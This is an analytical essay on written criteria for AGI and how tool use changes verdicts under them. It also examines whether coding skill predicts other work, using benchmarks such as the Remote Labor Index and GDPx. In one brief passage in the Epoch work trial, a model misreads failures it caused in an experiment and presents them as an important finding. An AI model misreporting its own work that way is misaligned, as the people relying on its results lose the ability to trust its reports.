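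Finally, a system may not have time to build a tool. If a child runs in front of a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour and a coding agent needs 30 seconds to write a suitable program, the car will have travelled more than 400 metres. Engineers can write or train the driving system in advance, just as human drivers take lessons before going out on the road. This preparation works for emergencies that someone has foreseen or that resemble earlier ones, but in a new kind of emergency the system has to act with the abilities it already has.

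## Written tests for AGI and their rules on tools and subsystems

Developers can make a system pass one more test by adding a part that does only that test. Criteria for AGI therefore need a rule about which parts count as the system's own. Several people have tried to write one, and their rules differ enough that the same system could qualify as AGI under one rule and not under another.

### Metaculus's four tasks

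One widely cited set of criteria comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. In January 2020 a user opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), and about 1,800 people have since forecast a date. A system qualifies if it can do four things that a typical college-educated person can do easily:

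1. Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and try to tell the program from a person.
2. Score at least 90% on sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
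4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs through a pyramid, collects keys and avoids skulls, and has to make many correct moves in a row before scoring any points. This makes it very hard for systems that learn by trying to increase their score. In 2015 a DeepMind network reached human level at many Atari games after about 38 days' worth of play on each, but it scored zero on this one.

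The system must also be "unified", a rule that the researcher Andy Matuschak quotes in full in his notes. It must be "a single system applicable to many problems", not a set of specialised sub-systems cobbled together. A unified system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game.

### A player that the model trained itself

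Suppose a language model does the first three tasks directly. For the fourth, it writes and runs a program that trains a small network on 80 hours of play, and the network explores all 24 rooms.

The rule could be read as excluding this system, because the network is a sub-system specialised to one of the four tasks and can't talk or answer questions about trophies or suitcases. It could also be read as allowing the system, because it excludes only those that are "simply" cobbled together, which suggests people joining four separate programs in order to pass. Here the language model made the network itself and could presumably make another for a different game.

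The examples in the rule don't settle the matter. If the language model only starts the training and reads the final score, it cannot report its progress during play. An engineer could fix this by sending the model the screen while the network plays. The model would then describe the ladders and skulls correctly but be no better at the game.

The time limit is also ambiguous. If the model trains ten players for 80 hours each and keeps the best, it is unclear whether the system has used 80 hours or 800.

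Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes a real case that is easier to judge. NetHack is a notoriously difficult dungeon game, and Kenny has never won it. In January 2026 he built a harness by hand and watched various models struggle. In September he let GPT-6 Astra build its own harness, and it won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Astra's harness presented the screen, sent moves in batches, kept notes in files and handled the tedious parts of play. Astra could also consult the game's source code. Kenny did not write or read any of the harness code.

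Astra still made the decisions, so it has a much better claim to be a unified system than a language model that hands the whole game to a separate network. Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time, so a slow model has more reason to delegate there than in NetHack, which waits for the player to move.

When the betting site Manifold opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Metaculus forecasters expected a qualifying system by 18 October 2025. One bettor bet against it, citing the game and the requirement that the system be unified.

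### One network can still be narrow

A company could instead train a single network on exactly the four tasks. The network would be unified, since it would use the same weights for everything, and it could talk about its reasoning. But it might be useless at a fifth task. The rule restricts how a system is put together but does little to limit how its developers prepare it.

This is a realistic possibility. In 2023 Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could already do the first three tasks. A year earlier, DeepMind had trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm.

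Defenders of the question reply that any single system able to do four such different things could in practice do many others. The Turing test partly supports this reply, because a judge may ask about anything and nobody can prepare by practising a fixed list of questions. But developers could train a system specifically for the other three tasks. A strict reading of "unified" would also exclude an agent that built itself a tool for an unfamiliar game, which is some evidence of generality, while accepting a network drilled on the four tasks, which is much weaker evidence.

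### The fine print and the current forecast

Some details that may have seemed harmless in 2020 still raise doubts. Old SAT papers are widely available online and companies rarely publish lists of their training data, so a model that answers every question correctly might have broken the limit of ten exams in its training data, and outsiders could not check. The 100-hour limit covers play of this one game, but not practice on similar games or reading walkthroughs. The phrase "the equivalent of" real-time play may allow the game to pause while a model computes its next move. Matuschak assumed that the game could not pause, and considered speed the main obstacle for GPT-4.

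Some people would not require a system to meet the exact terms of a written test. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes tests of an early version of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer through its screen. The tester thought AI systems had long since mastered the first three tasks in the criterion. Operator could not handle the real Montezuma's Revenge, so the tester made a simplified platform game, which Operator eventually won. The tester concluded that Operator met the criterion as its author had intended it.

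That conclusion is too generous, because seeing the screen is part of the task. Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool, but it got stuck on a ladder because it could not see itself moving, and it finished only after the tester explained the problem. The argument from intention is stronger for the newest models because they have almost solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but the question is still about this particular game.

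On 26 October 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. A year earlier the median was 17 October 2027, so it moved by only six weeks during a year of very fast progress. The forecast range started on 23 September 2026, a month before the listing, so some forecasts put the event in the past. Those forecasters either thought a system had already qualified or had not updated their forecasts.

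### The stricter question

Metaculus has a second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, with harder criteria and a similar rule about unified systems. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which people exchange text, images and audio, and in which, in the wording that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the judges try to "unmask the computer as an impostor";
- control suitable robotic equipment well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from the instructions;
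- average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each field;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, counting only one answer per problem.

Programming is one of four requirements, and doing well at it doesn't make up for failing another. Counting only one answer per problem also matters, because crediting the best of ten would hide most of the failures of a system that solves a problem only one time in three. A coding agent that writes ten drafts, runs them all and submits one falls between these two cases, because it submits a single answer but first makes the kind of selection the rule was meant to exclude.

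People disagree about whether this test is too easy or too hard. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the market price implied a 76% chance that it is too weak, but only a handful of people had traded, so the figure means little. The market's creator worried that a model unable to give itself new abilities might pass. Matuschak, by contrast, thought the criteria described a weak superintelligence. The median forecast is 8 November 2030, more than two and a half years earlier than it was in October 2025.

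### Ten abilities and the objection to workarounds

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper takes its criteria from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

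According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They gave each of their ten abilities 10 points and scored two models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
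| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues leave programming off their list and exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how, so a model gets no points for writing a chess engine. It could still gain points indirectly if graders let it write programs during the tests. One working-memory task is to put "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" in alphabetical order. A one-line program can do this, but a correct answer obtained that way is not evidence of working memory.

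Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for such workarounds, in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, developers make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by feeding it huge amounts of text at once, and for its unreliable recall by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge how close AGI is.

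The warning is sound for diagnosis, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues are attempting. A psychologist examining a patient with amnesia takes away his notebook to find out what he remembers. His family would let him keep it, because they want to know whether he can do the shopping.

They also argue that workarounds fail in practice, because long contexts take a lot of computation and do not scale to weeks of experience. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025. In MazeBench, GPT-6 Astra planned a route through a new room using a rule it had written in code some 25,000 actions earlier. As a possible solution, they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. They accept additions that change the model itself but distrust those that keep new knowledge in a separate store.

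### Does the average hide too much?

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, yet its total of 57 out of 100 suggests that it is more than halfway to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90% and still forget everything it learned. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average. For scores s₁ to sₙ and a number p, it is

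((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise unevenness more. Two scores of 90 and 10 average 50 at p = 1, 30 as p approaches 0, and 18 at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (the total Fourati uses) to 24%.

The idea is reasonable because memory and reasoning depend on each other, but the exact scores are sensitive to how zeros are handled. When p is zero or negative, a single zero makes the average zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the size of that number affects the result. With a minimum of one point in a hundred, GPT-5's score would be about 36% instead of 24%.

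Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which range from 10% to 18%. This is weak support because the two scales are unrelated. GPT-6.2 has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2, but that does not show that its abilities are nearly complete.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the grading rules because, although the psychological theory is fixed, graders still choose how to adapt human tests, how to weight the abilities and what memory conditions to allow. Two careful graders could therefore give the same coding agent very different total scores.

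The published scores are also too old to be a guide to current models. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, still relies on the 2025 figures.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) separates how many tasks a system can handle from how well it does them. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Systems from around 2024 reached only the level below these, "Emerging". AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and the chess machine Deep Blue are both classed as Virtuoso but narrow, so a system can rank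 high for performance without counting as general.

The levels don't depend on how a system works, so a coding agent gets full credit for what it does through programs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that general systems must also be able to learn new skills. By the same rule, building a tool for a new task should count as learning a new skill.

*Characterizing AI Agents* criticizes the framework for treating breadth as either "narrow" or "general", and proposes five levels instead. These would help classify coding agents, which may handle far more than one task but still far fewer than most tasks. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people, so a percentile "across most tasks" is hard to measure.

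### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but he had already agreed to a different standard in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the bet, which covers ten tasks, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. He receives $2,000 for a charity if he wins and pays $20,000 if he loses, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

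The tasks are:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
2. answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert;
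7. write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays that could win an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The coding task has its own rule: "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count." This addresses the problem of the Python asterisk, where other people supplied the method. The length requirement is also hard to meet. By the same arithmetic as for the Tower of Hanoi, a 10,000-line program has only about a 37% chance of being bug-free even if bugs average one per 10,000 lines. Human programmers reach high reliability by running and testing their code, so a ban on tools would make this task much harder than real programming work.

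Marcus and Brundage are also more flexible about sub-systems than Metaculus is. Ten separate systems would not count, but some tailoring is acceptable, since a person would also study films before writing a screenplay. They suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, and leave the decision to a panel of judges. A price limit is easier to apply than a requirement that the system be "unified", and it fits the idea that a general system should adapt cheaply.

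Early forecasts favoured Marcus. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 83%, and *2025 in AI predictions* records his own forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Those forecasts predate the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a serious candidate for meeting the discovery task, although the judges have not yet ruled.

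Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts in September 2026 by switching from the definition he had helped write to the harder ten tasks. The ten tasks, however, are ten months older than that definition. Forrester is right, though, that several of them demand more than most people can do. Few well-educated adults could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so a system could fully meet the 2025 definition and still fall short of what the bet requires.

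### One agent under five tests

A hypothetical coding agent shows how much the rules on tools matter. It sees, hears, reasons and converses as well as a well-educated adult, but its reactions are slow. It forgets everything between sessions and sometimes invents facts that it can't look up. It writes excellent programs, but it can run code, save files and search the web only with tools.

On Metaculus's first question, the agent passes the conversation, sentence and SAT tests. It is too slow to play Montezuma's Revenge itself, but with tools it trains a network that explores every room.

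Suppose a system attempts the tests in Metaculus's stricter question. It passes the conversation and the exam questions but cannot control a robot well enough to build the car. It solves 85% of the programming problems when it has to answer without running any code, and 95% when it can test its code first.

***A Definition of AGI.*** Without tools, the system scores 79%. It loses all 10 points for storing memories, 4 for avoiding invented facts and 7 of the 10 for speed. With tools, it saves notes, looks up facts and uses small programs for the speed tests, which include drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. If the graders accept this, it scores 100%. Under Fourati's method, the same change raises its score from about 33% to 100%.

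***Levels of AGI.*** Suppose an AI system matches the median skilled adult on 40% of a representative list of tasks without tools, and on 70% with them.

In the Marcus–Brundage tasks, the system can follow the film and the novel without tools. With tools, it can also check the biographies and legal briefs it writes, write programs to play new games, test its code and run a proof checker. It cannot write a prize-winning book or screenplay or make a great discovery.

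| Test | Tools forbidden | Tools allowed | Does the verdict flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first question | 3 of 4 tasks | 4 of 4 tasks | Only if the agent and its trained player count as one system |
| Metaculus, stricter question | 2 of 4 requirements | 3 of 4 requirements | No |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 79% | 100% | Only if graders accept the workarounds |
| *Levels of AGI* | Emerging | Competent | Yes |
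| Marcus–Brundage | 2 of 10 tasks | 7 of 10 tasks | No, it is one task short |

Allowing tools clearly turns a fail into a pass only under *Levels of AGI*, which disregards how a system gets its results. Tools don't produce a pass on the stricter Metaculus question, because the agent cannot gain manual dexterity by writing code, or on the Marcus–Brundage tasks, because no program it can write produces a great novel. In the other two cases, whoever interprets the rules decides.

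Forbidding tools can also skew a comparison. From 2016 the SAT let students use a calculator on 38 of its 58 mathematics questions, so a model without one takes a harder exam than the students it is compared with. A score means little unless the examiner states the test conditions beside it, as ARC Prize does with Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3.

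## Whether models that code well also do other work well

Some written tests for AGI include programming and others omit it. The choice would hardly matter if models that program well also did everything else well, because a coding test could stand in for all the others. Models with high coding scores tend to have high scores elsewhere. How much this correlation shows depends on how researchers combine the scores and which tasks they include.

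### How a general factor comes out of test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, explained the pattern. Statisticians call such a quantity a general factor, and in people it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores across a set of tests. Researchers now look for a general factor in AI models' scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests.

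Suppose many models take three tests, and the scores on any two of them correlate at 0.8. The analyst first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is

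(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6.

The three 1s are the variances of the tests, and the six 0.8s are the correlations between pairs, with each pair counted twice. This dimension therefore accounts for 2.6/3, or about 87%, of the variance, and the other two dimensions split the remaining 13% equally. If the tests were uncorrelated, each dimension would account for a third. For n tests that all correlate at r, the first dimension's share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which approaches r as n grows.

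A correlation between two tests measures whether models that score higher on one also tend to score higher on the other, not how well they do on either. If five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 out of 100 on coding and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on bicycle repair, the correlation is perfect and a single dimension accounts for all the variance, even though none of the models can repair a bicycle.

### One large dimension and a small one

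The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model with capability C can expect a score of about

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

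Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, found that the index's single number for each model closely predicts the model's scores on the separate benchmarks. This is evidence that one number is enough. The index alone would not show this, because it gives each model one number by design. The same analysis found that the first dimension accounted for about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and very different tests had similar weights: 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for a coding test and 0.25 for difficult mathematics.

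In a separate comparison, Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models' ranks at coding thus predict their ranks at mathematics almost as well as they predict their ranks on another coding test.

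The half of the variation that the first dimension doesn't explain is mostly noise, except for a second dimension of borderline statistical significance. Models high on this dimension did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or running a simulated office, and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, which is why it is called "Claudiness" in the analysis. A similar pattern persisted into 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model led the overall index but scored 164 on the software part, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1.

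The number of dimensions also depends on the choice of tests and models. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while one by Ilić found a single factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that do not cover the relevant abilities. Epoch AI's data also had many gaps, because few models are run on every test. The analysts filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may make the models' profiles look more alike than they are.

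### Why the correlation does not make coding the cause

Scores on different tests can correlate across AI models because newer models have usually had more computing power and better training data, so they beat older ones at nearly everything. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and two models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

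*Benchmark Scores* describes two possible explanations for why models' scores on different tasks rise together. In the "deep" explanation, models have a single underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are independent, but developers work on each of them because customers want them all. If the contingent explanation is right, better coding brings no improvement in law or design unless developers work on those too. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

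The choice of benchmarks exaggerates the pattern further. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them specifically. Programs, equations and multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, so developers can also train models on them by automatically rewarding correct answers. A factor drawn from such tests may therefore reflect how well models do on checkable work, and could be much weaker across tasks like comforting a child or writing a eulogy.

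Robots provide a way to separate coding skill from other causes of good performance. A coding agent controls a robot by writing code, so models that code better should also control robots better. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two skills across 21 language models. The newest models depart from this trend.

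| Upgrade | Average coding percentile | Change in robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | +317 points (odds × 6.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | +70 points (odds × 1.5) |

Google's model improved far more at coding but far less with robots. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and adjusting for a broad index of intelligence removes only 20 of those points. Playground suspects that some companies now train their models specifically to control robots, though it cannot confirm this from public results. If so, developers could improve this skill largely on its own despite the high correlation among earlier models, as in the contingent world.

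A general factor also describes a group of models, which can differ widely in breadth. In 2021, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure for individual systems. They plot the share of tasks a system solves at each level of difficulty. The system's capability is the area under this curve, and its generality is high when the curve drops sharply, meaning that the system solves nearly all tasks up to some difficulty and almost none beyond it.

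For example, a test might have ten tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty, five of them programming tasks. One model solves every task on the five easiest levels and none above, while another solves only the programming tasks, but all of them. Each solves 50 tasks, so they have equal capability, but the first is as general as a model of that capability can be and the second is a specialist. The result depends heavily on how difficulty is measured, because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for models.

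### Experiments with code in the training data

An experiment can avoid the confounders by varying the amount or kind of code a model trains on. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues did this in 2024 with models of between 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Compared with training on ordinary text alone, adding code helped coding most, improving performance twelvefold, but it also improved reasoning in natural language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%.

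Jackson Petty and colleagues found a less even pattern the same year. A larger proportion of code in the training data helped with mathematics and with tasks whose answers have a formal structure, but it could lower scores on tests of grammar and real-world knowledge. Code seems to have helped most with tasks that resembled it.

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues reported that models trained this way to write code had gained an average of only 0.65 percentage points in mathematics. Zhao's team trained two models of about 7 billion parameters to predict what programs return, work out inputs from outputs, and infer programs from examples. These models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Working through programs transferred better than writing them, so the kind of code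 training apparently matters a great deal.

Mathematics closely resembles programming, though, since both have exact answers and explicit steps. None of these results concerns work such as calming a customer or judging a design, and the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The results are evidence of some transfer from code to reasoning, but they give little reason to expect that coding alone will improve everything else.

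### Coding agents as freelancers

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests coding agents on jobs that are mostly not coding. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game development, worth more than $140,000 in all. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. People compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

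The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, probably because its figure leaves out some projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The 16.1% figure matches 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the testers appear to have finished the rest later.

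The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing in ordinary applications. They had more than 30 professional programs, a full day per project and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Several of the programs accept scripts, so an agent can model a ring or a building by writing code. These conditions made it easier for coding skill to carry over to other work, but the best agent still failed on five projects out of six. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other models had $50, which may explain part of its lead.

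In one project, a client wanted a new floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, and nobody could use it to build the bathroom in the picture. An automated judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI agents are weak at operating such software.

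The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but found it far too lenient with new ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A benchmark can therefore contribute to a strong general factor while greatly overstating how much of the work the models can do.

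### How long a task can a model complete?

METR measures a model's coding ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This works well for software because tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models too. In July 2025, METR compared fields and found horizons of roughly one to several hours in software and reasoning, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. Both were growing at similar rates. Models have improved greatly since then, so these horizons are out of date, but the gap shows how far a related skill can lag behind coding.

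On the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that took professionals longer, so the results do not fit a time horizon. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but failed at jobs people do faster, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. A flat curve like this indicates low generality by Hernández-Orallo's measure, if human time is used as the difficulty. However, human time is a questionable measure of difficulty here because it excludes training, and a musician who transcribes a song in twenty minutes may have trained for decades.

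### Office work with clear and unclear instructions

Models do much better when someone has already divided the work into separate, well-defined tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that in September 2025 experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Three months later, OpenAI reported a figure of 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

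At that time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index passed under 5% of projects. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both measure economically useful work, but most GDPval tasks ask for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the Index's freelance projects require 3D models, video or sound. Brand and Burnham (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026) add that the tasks in both are well defined and relatively self-contained. Even a perfect score would not mean that a model could do a whole job, which includes deciding what needs doing.

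AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, removes some of that help. A model receives thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files from a project lasting several weeks, and has to find what matters. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

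The 3% may make the work look worse than it was, because a single missed criterion fails a task, just as a single wrong move spoils a long Hanoi solution. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model had an 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. Its work would be mostly right, but a person would still need to find the faults. The 31 tasks on which every model missed at least half of the criteria are a clearer sign of weakness.

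### Two models that tie on benchmarks but not at work

Epoch AI tested models on its own work in the autumn of 2026. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about the same information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task, without help. Staff graded each result by the standard they would apply to a colleague, with 100% meaning the work is fit to use.

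Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra's code ran, but Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra misinterpreted these failures and presented them as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, but in the next round, Fable averaged 82% on Epoch AI's own work and Astra averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble recognising the main findings. They also preferred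 their own work to better work by people.

A 17-point gap between models with almost the same index score suggests that the index doesn't measure something that matters in research work. But if the November round had about as many tasks as October's, two or three bad results could account for much of the gap. The work also reflects one organisation's tastes.

Another test of professional work ranks the same two models differently. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in early November. GPT-6.2 Astra took first place later that month, ahead of Fable 5.2, even though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls Astra bad at software engineering.

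The best model overall was therefore comparatively weak at software engineering. This is hard to explain if coding skill drives performance everywhere else, but it is compatible with a broad general factor and some specialisation. The disagreement between GDPx and Epoch AI's tests is also a reason not to treat "other work" as a single category, since chip design and editing a research report differ from each other at least as much as either differs from coding.

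*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, compares Epoch AI's index with IQ, in which the size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. Two models that score 169 have similar results on the benchmarks in the index, but a gain from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement as one from 160 to 170. The scores also can't be converted into a share of jobs done.

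### Designing proteins with general models

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a case in which reasoning and code did enable a general model to work in another field, designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. A designer usually works out a three-dimensional shape that fits the target, finds a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and selects candidates for a laboratory to make. Biologists normally use specialised neural networks for these steps.

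OpenAI had its general-purpose GPT-6 models design protein shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to make. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins from GPT-6.2's designs that reached the laboratory (11%) bound to their targets. The binders covered five targets.

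The laboratory result is strong evidence in one respect, because the protein had to stick to its target. A plausible description could not have passed that test, whereas GPT-5.5's bathroom picture might have passed just by being plausible. The general model also produced a new shape for a particular target, which a person could not easily have looked up.

It is less clear how much GPT-6.2 contributed to the success. The specialised models may have found good sequences for mediocre shapes, or filtered out the many designs that would have failed. One test would be to give the same specialised models shapes from another source and compare how many of the resulting proteins bind. Success rates also vary widely between targets, so the 11% is hard to interpret without the rate that the usual methods achieve on the same five targets. The designs also depended on GPT-6.2's knowledge of proteins as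 well as its programming ability, so they do not show that training on code alone would have been enough.

The case fits the theoretical argument that a tool-builder can work in many fields by writing code. That argument is most plausible in cases like this one, where the geometry is easy to express as a program and an experiment can determine whether the product works.

### Where the gap is closing

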